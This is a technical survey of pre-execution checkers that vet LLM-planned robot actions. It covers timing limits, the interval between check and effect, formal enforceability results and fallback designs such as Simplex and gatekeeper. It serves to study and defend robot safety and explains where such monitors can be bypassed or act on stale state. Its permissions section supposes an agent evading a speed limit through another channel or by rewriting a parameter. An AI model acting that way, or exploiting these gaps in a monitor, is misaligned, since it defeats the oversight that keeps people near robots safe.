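# Checking robot actions before execution: what assurance a governance layer can give without real-time control

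## What a pre-execution checker does and where it sits in a robot

A pre-execution checker is software that approves, changes or refuses a robot's next action before the robot begins it. Robot developers have started adding these checkers because the planner, the component that chooses the action, is now often a large language model or a policy learned from data, and nobody can list in advance everything such a planner might propose. The checker compares each proposed action with explicit rules, such as where the robot may drive and how fast, and passes on only what the rules permit. Recent papers use the term "governance layer" for the checker together with its rule base, its log and a way for a person to intervene.

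Most checkers are ordinary programs running on ordinary computers. They usually return a result quickly, but they are not guaranteed to meet a fixed deadline, and they do not control the motors. The assurance they can give about a moving robot therefore depends a good deal on the layers around them.

### From the planner down to the motors

The planner sits at the top and turns a goal into steps. It is usually the slowest part. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that when a general-purpose language model writes the plan as program code, each call takes tens of seconds, and the scene no longer matches the plan by the time the arm moves. Planners that output waypoints for the arms directly are faster. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports 1,094 milliseconds per plan on a real two-armed robot. Planning took longer than the movement each plan covered, so the arms waited for 71%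 of the running time. A redesign cut the planning time to 125 milliseconds.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) places the checker at time scales between milliseconds and seconds, below planning that takes minutes and above interlocks that act in under 50 milliseconds. An interlock is a condition that the controller tests in the same cycle in which it would execute the command.

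Below the checker, a motion planner turns the approved step into a path, such as a route around the shelves for a mobile base or a sequence of joint angles for an arm. In many newer robots, a learned policy does part of this job directly from camera images. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes systems in which the reasoning model runs 2 to 10 times a second and the learned policy beneath it runs 30 to 200 times a second. Because the checker sits above these layers, it often approves a step like "drive to the packing station" before any route exists.

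The controller then converts the path into motor signals in a fast, periodic loop. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives a cycle time of 1 to 10 milliseconds for arms and 10 to 100 milliseconds for driving. Language models are not used in this loop because their response time varies. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that putting a model directly in the loop risks latency spikes and oscillating motion.

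*HALO* (2026) describes nested loops of this kind on a humanoid robot. The system computes a path once, at the start of each episode. A learned policy issues a motion command every 500 milliseconds, and the whole-body controller runs every 20 milliseconds, using the latest command until a new one arrives. Each command therefore governs 25 controller cycles. If a person steps in front of the robot during the third cycle, the command stays the same for the remaining 22.

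The safety-rated layer is a separate set of certified functions, such as protective stops and speed limits, that act independently of the planner and the checker and must meet a reliability level set by safety standards. D'Agati and colleagues leave torque limits, collision envelopes and certified stops to this layer, and emergency stops run through it without reaching the checker. An ordinary stop request from a planner does go to the checker, which approves any well-formed request regardless of the state of the plant. They reason that refusing when in doubt is the right default for commands that start a machine, but not for those that halt it.

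*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the checking between a decision gate, which screens plans, and an action gate, which constrains individual control commands just before the robot executes them. The pre-execution checker corresponds to the decision gate. Kim and colleagues accept that this gate may lag, because judging whether a plan makes sense can take a large model, and they want the action gate to act cautiously until the decision gate returns a result.

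### What the checker receives and returns

In a warehouse, a mobile robot's planner might propose carrying a tote, a plastic bin of goods, to a packing station at 1.5 metres per second.

The checker receives the proposal as a structured record. Qin and colleagues give each of the robot's skills a manifest. Their sample manifest for grasping an object lists the inputs (which object, which grasp), the preconditions (object visible, arm ready), the expected result, the permission required, the risk level, a way to back out (release and retract) and the environments in which the skill may run. D'Agati and colleagues' record adds the time of the planner's decision, how long that decision stays fresh, the deadline for sending the command on, and the plant conditions the decision relies on. For the tote, the record might name the delivery skill, the station, the speed, a freshness limit of two seconds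 and the assumption that the station is running.

Against this record the checker holds several kinds of rule:

- **Permissions** fix which functions the planner may use at all. *ROSClaw* (2026) connects language-model agents to robots through ROS 2, the open-source software by which the parts of many robots exchange messages. Its validator blocks and logs any call to an interface outside an allowlist. A speed limit alone would be easy to get round, because an agent could send its command over a different channel or rewrite a parameter.
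- **Zones** tie limits to places. The tote robot may have to stay out of the loading dock, or slow down where people walk.
- **Preconditions** must be true of the world now: the tote is on board, the station is running. In the system of D'Agati and colleagues these are plain comparisons between a stored value and a constant, and a missing value counts as a refusal.
- **Temporal rules** concern the order and overlap of events. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) tests one of these on a robot that carries a box over five metres. After two metres a request arrives to open the gripper. Without the checker the gripper opens and releases the box. With it, the request fails, because a rule forbids opening the gripper while the robot is navigating.

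The checker usually gives one of four answers, which Qin and colleagues call allow, modify, deny and escalate. Escalate hands the decision to a person. With modify, the checker might approve the tote delivery at a lower speed, so the planner need not start again. The checker in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) instead authorizes, defers or rejects, and it defers whenever a critical fact is unknown. D'Agati and colleagues let a request name a slower version of itself as a substitute, but their checker accepts only substitutes it can apply. Otherwise a request for "reduced speed" would run at full speed without warning.

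Each answer covers only one request. In the gripper experiment, the robot kept driving after the refusal because refusing one action does not stop another that is already running. That was harmless with a box in a closed gripper, but this kind of checker cannot stop a delivery already under way without another mechanism to cancel it.

### Fast on average is not hard real-time

A system is hard real-time if it responds within a fixed deadline every time. According to Kay (2016), in *Proposal for Implementation of Real-time Systems in ROS 2*, a missed deadline is a failure of the system in hard real-time, while a soft real-time system is designed to meet its deadlines but keeps running when it misses one. IEEE's *Real-time systems* points out that the requirement is predictable timing rather than speed, so a slow system can qualify, and a fast one that cannot guarantee its schedule does not.

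A demonstration in the ROS documentation shows that a control loop with a low average delay can still occasionally run very late. The program in ROS's *Understanding real-time programming* controls a pendulum and records how late each update of its loop arrives. Updates were about 20 microseconds late on average and 2.75 milliseconds late at worst. An older version of the page, ROS's *Real Time Programming*, compares these figures with a loop that should run every millisecond, so the average delay is 2% of a cycle and the worst is nearly three cycles.

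The published timings of checkers do not establish an upper bound on how long a check can take. Qin and colleagues measured a mean of 0.47 microseconds for the two checks that precede an action, and 99% of the checks finished within 0.72 microseconds. That is thousands of times shorter than a control cycle, and they conclude that the checker is no bottleneck. But they give no maximum, and they timed only the evaluation of the rules, inside a simulation written in Python. By their own estimate, a real ROS 2 system adds 100 to 500 microseconds for each message exchange, which is at least two hundred times as long as the check itself. D'Agati and colleagues timed the whole request, including reading the plant's state, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. Their median was about 6 milliseconds, more than ten thousand times the mean from the simulation.

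Worst-case response times would be hard to bound on the usual robot software. Blass, Hamann and colleagues wrote in *Automatic Latency Management for ROS 2* (2021) that there was little sign of anyone in the ROS ecosystem using real-time theory to do this, partly because the methods require expertise and partly because a robot's workload is so unpredictable.

A delay in the checker's answer matters most when safety depends on that answer arriving. At 1.5 metres per second, the tote robot travels about four millimetres in 2.75 milliseconds, and if it is standing still when it submits its request, a late approval only delays its work. But a checker that usually takes 6 milliseconds and occasionally hangs for a second cannot be relied on to stop the robot in front of a person, because the robot travels 1.5 metres in that second. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limit for reflexive collision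 avoidance and for control loops faster than a millisecond, where they leave safety to the controller or to hardware.

### Three claims about one delivery

In this report, assurance means a justified claim about a stated property. "The checker makes the robot safe" does not qualify because it names no property that anyone could test. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, prove that every request that reaches the robot has passed both of their checks, provided the robot accepts commands from no other source. In their simulation, 17 of 507 unauthorized actions still got through. This does not contradict the proof, which establishes that the checks took place but not that they gave the right answer. Kim and colleagues similarly base assurance on a boundary that no command can bypass and that engineers can audit separately, without assuming that any model behind it is correct.

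Suppose the checker has approved the tote robot's delivery, but the robot is still finishing another job. While the command waits, an operator pauses the packing station to clear a jam, and a person walks into the aisle.

D'Agati and colleagues build their paper on a close relative of this case, in which a language model decides to restart a conveyor, an operator pauses the line while the command is in transit, and the command that arrives is perfectly well formed but rests on a state that no longer exists. They call the problem the execution gap, and a formal model of the instants between decision and effect makes it precise. For the tote robot, three different claims are at stake:

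1. The delivery complied with the policy when the checker approved it.
2. The delivery still complied at the effect, the moment the wheels began to turn.
3. The drive that followed was physically safe.

The action complied with the policy when it was checked but not when it took effect, assuming the policy requires the station to be running. Physical safety is a separate matter, because it depends on whether the robot detects the person and brakes in the remaining distance. The checker approved a destination and a speed, but it had no data on the braking distance with a full tote or on someone who had not yet entered the aisle.

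None of the three implies another. A drive to a paused station through an empty aisle breaks the policy but hurts nobody. If the station is running and a person is behind a shelf, the same drive can satisfy every rule and still end in a collision, because either no rule covers people in aisles or no sensor reports them to the checker. A delivery that the checker should have refused may end safely because a certified scanner stopped the robot.

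These claims are easy to confuse because a log entry marked "approved" looks like evidence for all of them. D'Agati and colleagues guard against this by recording authorization, release and effect as separate states. If a command is released but the machine sends no report back, its effect stays recorded as unknown. On the first claim, they also note that a request can satisfy every condition it declares and still omit the one that matters, so the operator has to be able to attach mandatory conditions that no planner can remove.

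A checker can best support compliance at the check, provided its rules are right and its data are accurate. To support physical safety or compliance at the effect, it may need help from lower-level components, such as a controller that tests the station's state in the same cycle in which it would start the wheels, or a safety-rated stop that works regardless of the checker's result. It remains unclear which of these three claims a checker without real-time control can support, and how much lower-level help each one requires.

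## Formal limits of a check made before the action

A checker influences a robot by withholding commands. Computer security researchers worked out what any program with that power can guarantee, and most of their results carry over to robots. However, they assumed that nothing happens between the check and the action, which is not always true of robots. A recent model of industrial cells accounts for that interval.

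### What blocking can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that inspects each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break a policy. The monitor's decision can depend only on the steps so far and the one proposed, not on later steps or on what the program might have done instead. Schneider derived three conditions a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. The policy must determine whether a run of the program is acceptable without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can correct the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps.

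Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property, meaning that some particular bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous. For example, "No delivery starts while the packing station is paused" is a safety property. "Every tote eventually arrives" is not one, because a missing tote may still arrive later. The monitor can therefore never detect a violation, and refusing commands would not make the tote arrive.

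Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the theory to AI agents whose actions cannot be undone. Ray proves that a gate in front of such an agent can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, provided it gets correct answers to factual questions such as whether the station is running. Letting the gate replace one action with another, as when a checker lowers the speed of a delivery, adds no policies to that set. A monitor that can hold actions and release them later can also enforce some rules that a gate deciding immediately cannot, such as the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It does this by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives.

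The requirement that answers be correct is hard to meet for a robot, where they often come from a camera or a second model. Ray treats fallible judges separately. Any given set of information limits how well judges can trade off missing violations against refusing harmless actions, and combining judges that work from the same information cannot overcome that limit. Ray's theorem on enforceable policies also does not account for how long the gate takes to answer.

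Schneider also requires that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor and that no relevant step bypass it. On the tote robot, the relevant steps would include commands from a joystick or a maintenance tool.

### Events the checker cannot refuse

A monitor that works by terminating the program still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Terminating the program does not stop the clock, so the wait still exceeds the limit. If the rule counts program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because it can stop the steps.

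Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory. They divide events into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. Two of their policies show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed.
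- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. The monitor cannot enforce this. After the third tick the policy is still intact and there is nothing to refuse. The fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor cannot refuse a tick. Terminating the program earlier would be wrong too, since the delivery might have come in time.

A monitor can enforce a policy if and only if each violation comes from an event that the monitor could have prevented, a program can decide whether a partial run still complies, and the policy holds before anything has happened.

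The tote robot's operator might want a rule that no delivery starts while the scanner reports a person in the aisle. Only a "drive" command can break this rule, so the checker can enforce it by refusing the command. The operator might instead want a rule that the robot never moves while a person is in the aisle. The checker cannot enforce this one, because a person can break it by stepping into the aisle when the robot is already moving. It also cannot enforce a rule that the robot must stand still within half a second of someone entering, for the same reason it cannot enforce the delivery deadline.

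A formal proof can hide this difference, depending on how it defines the policy. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves a theorem about whole runs of an AI system, including events in the outside world. Its policy restricts only the events that the system controls, so an event in the outside world can never count as a violation. The theorem is correct, but for the tote robot it would cover only "drive" commands, not the person.

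One way to prevent more by refusing actions is to enforce a stricter policy, since, as Schneider points out, a monitor that does so also enforces every looser policy that follows from it. The operator could fit the aisle with gates and have the checker approve "drive" only while the gates are locked. A person then could not step into the aisle during a delivery. But the checker would also refuse deliveries when the gates were unlocked and the aisle would have stayed empty, and the protection of people would depend on the lock at least as much as on the checker.

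### Five instants between decision and effect

In Schneider's setting the monitor intercepts a step just before the program takes it. D'Agati and colleagues separate five instants that this picture merges. For the tote delivery they are:

1. The decision, when the planner settles on the delivery.
2. The validation, when the checker evaluates the request against its rules.
3. The last check, when the software reads the relevant state for the final time.
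4. The release, when the approved command leaves for the controller.
5. The effect, when the wheels begin to turn.

The times are ordered t_d < t_v ≤ t_ℓ < t_m ≤ t_a. The last check (t_ℓ) may coincide with the validation (t_v), but the release (t_m) always comes after the last check. The checker therefore never reads the state at the time of the release or of the effect (t_a).

A request's freshness limit and its deadline both depend on its age, which is hard to establish because the planner and the checker often run on different computers whose clocks disagree. If the clocks differ by at most ε and the deadline is d, the checker must reject any request whose measured age exceeds d − ε to be sure that the true age is within d. The checker cannot verify ε on its own. Even a recent decision can be wrong, since an operator may pause a line one millisecond after the planner has decided to start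 it.

### Why a check on a copy always leaves an interval

Most checkers read a replica, a copy of the system's state that can lag behind the original. In the cell that D'Agati and colleagues describe, the line's controller holds the authoritative record of whether the line is running or paused. It reports changes to a central store, which the checker reads.

Suppose a report takes 20 milliseconds to reach the store, and the conveyor starts 10 milliseconds after the checker's last read. If the operator pauses the line 15 milliseconds before that read, the store still holds "running", so the checker approves the action and the conveyor starts 25 milliseconds after the pause. If the operator pauses the line 5 milliseconds after the read, the checker misses the pause even if the store was up to date when it was read. The checker misses any pause within an unprotected interval of 30 milliseconds,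 from 20 milliseconds before the read to 10 milliseconds after it. Faster computers and networks shorten this interval but do not remove it.

The store can put events into an exact order, although this does not shorten the unprotected interval. It compares the state and records the authorization in one indivisible operation, which D'Agati and colleagues call an atomic commit, so every update falls either before or after the authorization. An update that comes before the authorization blocks the command. If the update comes later, the command still goes out, but the log shows afterwards that it was based on an outdated state.

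When a supervisor stops a machine, an earlier command to start it may already be on its way. The system of D'Agati and colleagues records the time of each stop in the store, and the last check then refuses any command for that machine that was decided before the stop. However, a start command that has already passed its last check still goes out after the stop.

Removing the interval between the check and the action requires the component that owns the state to make the check itself, in the same step that produces the effect. If the controller tests whether the line is running and starts the conveyor within one cycle, no pause can occur between the test and the start. A pause in the next cycle stops the conveyor as usual.

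Software agents that don't control machines have the same problem. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes an agent that reads a file and queues a change to it for approval, while a second session writes a newer version of the file. Nobody has revoked the approval for the first agent's change, so the change passes every check on its approval and overwrites the newer version. To prevent this, the write operation itself has to compare version numbers, because if the comparison happens earlier, even just before the write, another session can change the file in between.

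### The five assumptions behind the controller's check

The controller can make the final test in two ways. With an interlock it tests the conditions themselves, for example that the line is running. With what D'Agati and colleagues call a version-conditional command, the command carries a version number, a counter that goes up when the state changes. The controller executes the command only if its own counter still has the value that the checker read. They show that such a command can never take effect on a state that violates its conditions, as long as five assumptions hold:

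1. The controller is the only component that writes the state in question.
2. The version number goes up whenever a value that the conditions depend on changes, and ideally at no other time.
3. The replica stores each value together with its version number, so that the number in the command belongs to the value the checker evaluated.
4. No version number recurs while a command carrying it could still arrive, even after a restart.
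5. The controller makes the check and starts the action in the same cycle.

The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the engineer's main task is to make them true. The fourth is easy to get wrong. In one of D'Agati and colleagues' test programs, the counter resets to zero after a restart, and it also runs out of numbers after about 327 seconds and begins repeating old values. Their deadlines were far shorter than that and no controller restarted during a test, but they note that a real installation would need a counter that keeps its value through restarts. The fifth assumption limits the result to the start of the action. If the operator pauses the station two seconds into the drive, the delivery has already passed the test.

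The result fits the conveyor well, because one controller both owns the line's state and starts the belt. It fits the tote robot less well, because the station's controller owns the station's running state, while the robot's controller starts the wheels. Even if the robot's controller tests the station's state in the cycle in which it starts the wheels, it is testing a copy, so the unprotected interval returns. It can close the interval only for state it owns, such as whether the robot is in manual mode. D'Agati and colleagues accept this limit. When conditions depend on several owners, their guarantee covers only the part that belongs to the controller executing the command. Covering all the conditions together would require a distributed transaction, in which several computers commit to a change together or not at all, and they do not provide one.

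The result gives no assurance about the person in the aisle, because no component owns a person's position. Only the person can change it, and a scanner reading is just a copy that goes out of date when the person moves.

### Changes that someone undoes before the check

Suppose that between the validation and the last check, the operator pauses the packing station, reaches in to clear a jam, and restarts it. The station is running at the last check, so a test of present values passes. Whether the delivery should go ahead is a question of policy. A tote delivery to a packing station probably should, but an operator may well want a fresh decision on a command that starts a machine someone has just reached into. D'Agati and colleagues give the example of a guard door that someone opens and closes while a command waits.

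An interlock checks only present values, so it cannot detect a change that was made and then reversed during the pause. A version number can detect it, because the number rises when the change is made and does not fall when the change is reversed. How much else it detects depends on its scope. A global version rises with every update to the store, a read-set version only when a value named in the request's conditions changes, and a predicate-truth version only when one of those conditions switches between true and false.

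For example, a delivery might have two conditions, that the station is running and that the robot's battery is above 30%. The table shows which version numbers increase, and therefore which updates cause the checker to refuse the delivery.

| Update between validation and last check | Global | Read-set | Predicate-truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor elsewhere reports a new temperature | goes up | unchanged | unchanged |
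| The station reports "running" again, with no change | goes up | unchanged | unchanged |
| The battery falls from 81% to 80% | goes up | goes up | unchanged |
| The operator pauses and restarts the station | goes up | goes up | goes up |

The predicate-truth version gives the right answer in all four cases if the policy requires the conditions to have held without a break. It takes extra computation, because the store has to re-evaluate every condition that an update touches. It also works only if each intermediate state reaches the store. If the station's controller reports once a second and the pause lasts half a second, the store may never record the pause, and then no version number increases.

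*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite problem, in which version checks refuse safe actions. Its example is a data snapshot that an agent wants to promote. A routine audit entry and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unfit for promotion. A version check refuses in both cases, whereas a test of the facts at the moment of writing refuses only after the failed validation. This is a good argument against broad versions, but a test of present facts, like the interlock, would miss a failure that someone had reversed in the meantime. Predicate-truth versions avoid most of the unnecessary refusals and still record the interruption.

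### The probability of a change in the interval

If relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate λ, the probability that at least one falls within an interval of length Δ is

1 − exp(−λΔ).

The probability that no change arrives in an interval Δ is exp(−λΔ), so the probability of at least one change is 1 − exp(−λΔ). When λΔ is small, this is close to λΔ, so halving the interval roughly halves the risk. D'Agati and colleagues use 1 − exp(−λΔ) for both the risk that remains after the last check and the rate of needless refusals.

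Suppose something that matters to the delivery changes once a minute on average, so that λ is 1/60 per second. If a language model takes one second to produce the plan and nothing checks the state again, the probability of a change is 1 − exp(−1/60), or about 1.7%. If a person takes ten seconds to confirm the plan, the probability is 1 − exp(−1/6), or about 15%. At a thousand deliveries a day, about 17 would be affected with the one-second delay and about 150 with the ten-second delay.

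If a check just before the release shortens the unprotected interval to 5 milliseconds, the probability falls to about 1 in 12,000, or one delivery every twelve days. A late check on a replica is therefore well worth having, even though it can never reduce the probability to zero. Whether one delivery every twelve days is acceptable depends on what the change is, since the result could be a tote waiting at a paused station or an injury to someone whose hands are on a conveyor when it starts.

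The same formula gives the share of valid commands refused because a version number is too broad. If the store receives 20 unrelated updates a second and 10 milliseconds pass between validation and last check, checking a global version refuses about 18% of valid commands. Checking a read-set version avoids these refusals, because unrelated updates do not advance it.

All these figures assume that changes occur independently of one another and of when the planner acts, which is often untrue. A jam may be most likely just after a tote arrives, which may also be when the planner proposes the next delivery. In a factory's production log, D'Agati and colleagues found that changes were far more common after decisions made the moment a machine became idle than after decisions spread over its idle time. Regular timing also breaks the assumption. If the station pauses for the same few seconds of every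 minute and the planner runs on the same schedule, the command may arrive during the pause every time or never. The formula is useful for judging which delays matter, but it doesn't support claims about a particular accident rate well.

### Approvals with a margin

Some quantities cannot change very fast, and for those an approval can outlast a delay without any appeal to probability. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, set out the argument for a single measured quantity with a threshold. Call the distance between the present value and the threshold the margin, m. If the quantity moves by at most b in each control step, it moves by at most Kb in K steps. An approval therefore still holds after K steps as long as

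Kb ≤ m.

K has to count from when the sensor took its reading, because counting from when the checker answered would leave out the time the checker needed. Shraga and colleagues divide the whole delay by the length of a control step and round up, so a delay of 2 seconds with steps of 0.25 seconds gives K = 8.

Suppose the tote robot is standing still and may start only if the nearest person is at least 3 metres away. The scanner measures 5 metres, so the margin is 2 metres. If nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second, the distance shrinks by at most 0.5 metres per step, and the approval stays valid for four steps, or one second. A delay of 2 seconds would require a margin of 4 metres. If a human took 10 seconds to confirm the action, the margin would have to be 20 metres, and few warehouse aisles have room for that.

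Unlike the controller's check, this argument works for something that no component owns, because it needs only a limit on how fast the world can change. It does not work for a station that is either running or paused, because the station can switch between the two in a single step, which leaves no margin. The limit must also hold for the quantity as the robot measures it. If a person steps out from behind a shelf, the measured distance to the nearest person may drop from 5 metres to 1 in one step, although nobody moved faster than 2 metres per second. The rule covers only the wait before the robot starts moving, because after that the robot's own motion also uses up distance.

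The check's assurance holds only if b is a true upper limit on speed. It might be for another robot, if a safety-rated speed limit enforces it. For a person, 2 metres per second is an assumption about behaviour, and someone who runs will exceed it.

Often b is unknown, and Shraga and colleagues' Freshness-Bounded Shield estimates it from recent data. The method keeps a running average of changes, with a weight of 10% on the latest change and 90% on the previous average, and divides the margin by that average to get the number of steps for which an approval lasts. This reduced the share of expired approvals in their simulations, but they call the method a heuristic, not a safety certificate. The average is lower than the largest past change whenever the changes differ, and the next change could be larger than any before it.

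The error can be large when someone starts moving towards the robot, which is when an accurate estimate matters most. Suppose the person 5 metres away has been standing still long enough that the running average is practically zero, and then starts walking towards the robot at 2 metres per second. After one step the distance is 4.5 metres and the margin is 1.5 metres. The running average has risen only to 0.05 metres per step, so the method estimates that the approval will stay valid for another 30 steps, unless its built-in cap sets a lower limit. At the person's actual speed, the margin reaches zero after three more steps.

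## Approvals that stay safe when the checker is slow

The monitors in these formal results could only withhold commands. That does little for a robot already in motion, which may carry on with the last command it received. Control engineers solve this by having the checker approve a movement only together with a fallback, a manoeuvre verified in advance such as braking to a stop. A small program next to the controller, the local component, starts the fallback by itself if no new approval arrives. The robot therefore stops safely if the checker is slow or crashes.

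This is the strongest theoretical case for a checker without hard deadlines, but the local component must then meet them instead.

### The argument by induction

Suppose the checker approves plans of the form "drive for two seconds, then brake and stay there", and call the plan that the tote robot currently holds its committed plan. The claim is that at every moment the rest of the committed plan is safe, however long the robot has to follow it. The proof has four steps:

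1. At the start, the robot is standing still in a permitted place and its committed plan is to stay there, so the claim holds.
2. Assume that the claim holds now and that the planner proposes two more seconds of driving. The checker adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the proposal and tests the whole plan.
3. If the plan passes and the answer arrives in time, it replaces the committed plan. The claim holds because the checker has just verified the new plan.
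4. If the checker refuses, answers late or crashes, the robot keeps the old plan. What remains of a safe plan is also safe, so the claim still holds.

The robot can repeat steps 2 to 4 indefinitely, and no step limits how long the checker may take. A slow checker only makes the robot brake more often.

The "in time" condition in step 3 has to account for the robot moving while the checker works. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels 0.75 metres during a half-second check, so a plan verified from its old position no longer starts where the robot is. The checker therefore has to choose a future handover time, work out where the committed plan will have taken the robot by then, and verify the new plan from that position.

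Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a finite check can show that a plan is safe forever. They assume a backup set, which is a set of safe states with a controller that keeps the robot inside it. For the tote robot, this could be every state in which it stands still in a permitted place with its brakes on. A candidate plan follows the planner's route until a switch time t_s and then follows a fallback that reaches the backup set within T_B seconds. If every state from now until t_s + T_B is safe, all later states are safe too, because the backup controller keeps the robot in the set. With two seconds of driving and half a second of braking, the checker must examine 2.5 seconds of motion, or about 3.4 metres of aisle.

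The proof covers only what the engineer includes in the definition of "safe". Braking can keep the robot from hitting the shelves, but it cannot restart a paused packing station. A fallback therefore helps show that the motion was physically safe, but does little to show that the delivery still complied with the policy when the action took effect.

### Simplex and SOTER: switching to a trusted controller

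The Simplex architecture keeps a trusted controller in reserve. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, normally drives the robot but has no guarantee. A high-assurance controller is simpler, and engineers have analysed where it works. A decision module switches between them.

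The decision module chooses between the learned controller and the high-assurance controller using the region of attraction, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller is certain to stabilise the robot. Engineers reduce this region by removing states that break a safety rule, such as being more than a metre off the path. In each control period, the module predicts the next state under the learned controller's command. If that state is inside the reduced region, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, the high-assurance controller takes over and keeps control for a minimum time, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make a robot unstable.

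Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer as the run-time safeguard for machines that use large pretrained models. Simplex tolerates a slow or faulty planner but not a slow decision module. If the module misses a cycle, the learned controller keeps running unchecked, and its next command may carry the robot out of the safe region. A checker without real-time guarantees can therefore sit above a Simplex system but cannot serve as its decision module.

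A checker can make decisions less often if each decision looks further ahead. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for drones and other robots in which a decision module runs once every Δ seconds. The module switches to the trusted controller if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. It looks 2Δ ahead because one period passes before the next decision, and the trusted controller may then wait up to another period before it runs.

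The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often.
- A robot in the safe set stays there as long as the trusted controller is in charge.
- There is a smaller "safer" set from which no commands at all can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. The untrusted controller gets control back only in this smaller set.

The proof is again by induction, over the module's decisions. If the trusted controller stays in charge, the second condition guarantees safety from then on. If control returns to the untrusted controller, the third condition guarantees safety for the next 2Δ, and the module decides again after Δ. If the untrusted controller stays in charge, the module has just confirmed that the system will stay safe for 2Δ, so one full period of guaranteed safety will remain at the next decision. If the module then takes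 control away, the trusted controller runs at least once within that period. The proof requires knowing only the range of commands the untrusted controller can issue.

Under this condition, the slower the check, the farther from a shelf the module must switch when the tote robot is moving. Suppose "safe" means that the robot can still brake before reaching the shelf ahead. The robot needs 0.375 metres to stop from its top speed of 1.5 metres per second if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At that speed, the module must switch when the shelf is closer than 0.375 + 1.5 × 2Δ metres, which is about 0.44 metres if Δ is 20 milliseconds and about 1.9 metres if Δ is half a second.

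Desai and colleagues compared times on a drone course. The untrusted controller alone took 10 seconds on average but could collide with obstacles, the trusted controller alone took 24 seconds, and the combination took 14.

SOTER allows a long period, but the period is still a hard deadline. If a decision comes after 2Δ instead of Δ, the reserve that the proof depends on is gone.

### gatekeeper and fail-safe trajectories: approving the ending first

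A checker that may answer at any time, or never, must supply a fallback with each approval. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) introduced a module that does this, and Agrawal and Panagou later developed its theory. The module sits between the planner and the controller. It joins the planner's route to a fallback at various switch times, tests these candidates and commits to the best valid one. If no candidate is valid, the module keeps the previously committed trajectory, as in step 4 of the induction.

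The search takes little computation because the module varies only one number, the switch time. Agrawal and Panagou tested the module on a formation of aircraft that had to avoid obstacles and weapon ranges. The module found nearly optimal trajectories in 1% of the time a general optimisation program took.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule as an algorithm, little of which has to be fast. An approval sets a countdown to the switch time. The robot follows the planner while the countdown is above zero and the fallback when it reaches zero. Between updates, the algorithm only subtracts elapsed time and checks for zero, which a simple timer could do.

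The gatekeeper paper compares its method with an older one, Model Predictive Shielding, which tests only one switch time, the next update. The paper proves that gatekeeper leaves the planner's command unchanged wherever the older method does, and sometimes in other states too. Suppose the tote robot has to cross a junction where it must never stand still. If the robot may drive only until the next update before stopping, the checker may find no safe place for it to stop and refuse the crossing. A longer candidate, which drives across and brakes on the far side, can pass. It also gives a slow checker more time before the next answer is due. But the robot then crosses using an older observation, so the checker must be able to predict traffic at the junction for the whole crossing.

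Kim, Menon and colleagues also point out that all these methods test whether the fallback is safe, not whether the planner's own route would have been. The methods can therefore interrupt a drive that would have ended well.

Fail-safe trajectories apply the same idea to road traffic. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) compute every position that other road users could reach while obeying the traffic rules. The car may follow a new trajectory only if both its first part and an emergency manoeuvre branching off from it to a safe state avoid all of those positions. If verification fails or takes too long, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre verified in the previous round. This guarantees that the car does not cause an accident as long as other road users obey the rules, though a driver who runs a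 red light can still hit it.

*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) presents a method that does the slow part of the verification before the robot sets out. It computes which places the robot could reach with each of a family of trajectories, all of which include a fail-safe manoeuvre. While driving, the robot only has to compare those places with predictions of where obstacles will be. The guarantee assumes that the predictions are correct.

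### Reference governors: keeping the last admissible target

A reference governor sits in front of an existing controller and adjusts the target, or reference, that the controller tracks. It admits a reference only if the robot could track it forever without breaking a constraint. If r is the reference that the planner wants and v the one the governor passes on, the usual rule is

v(new) = v(old) + κ · (r − v(old)),

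where κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that gives an admissible result. With κ = 1 the planner gets what it asked for. With κ = 0 the old reference stays, and this is always permissible, because the governor admitted the old reference on the condition that it could stay forever. If the governor gives no answer in some cycle, the controller keeps tracking the last reference, and no separate fallback manoeuvre is necessary.

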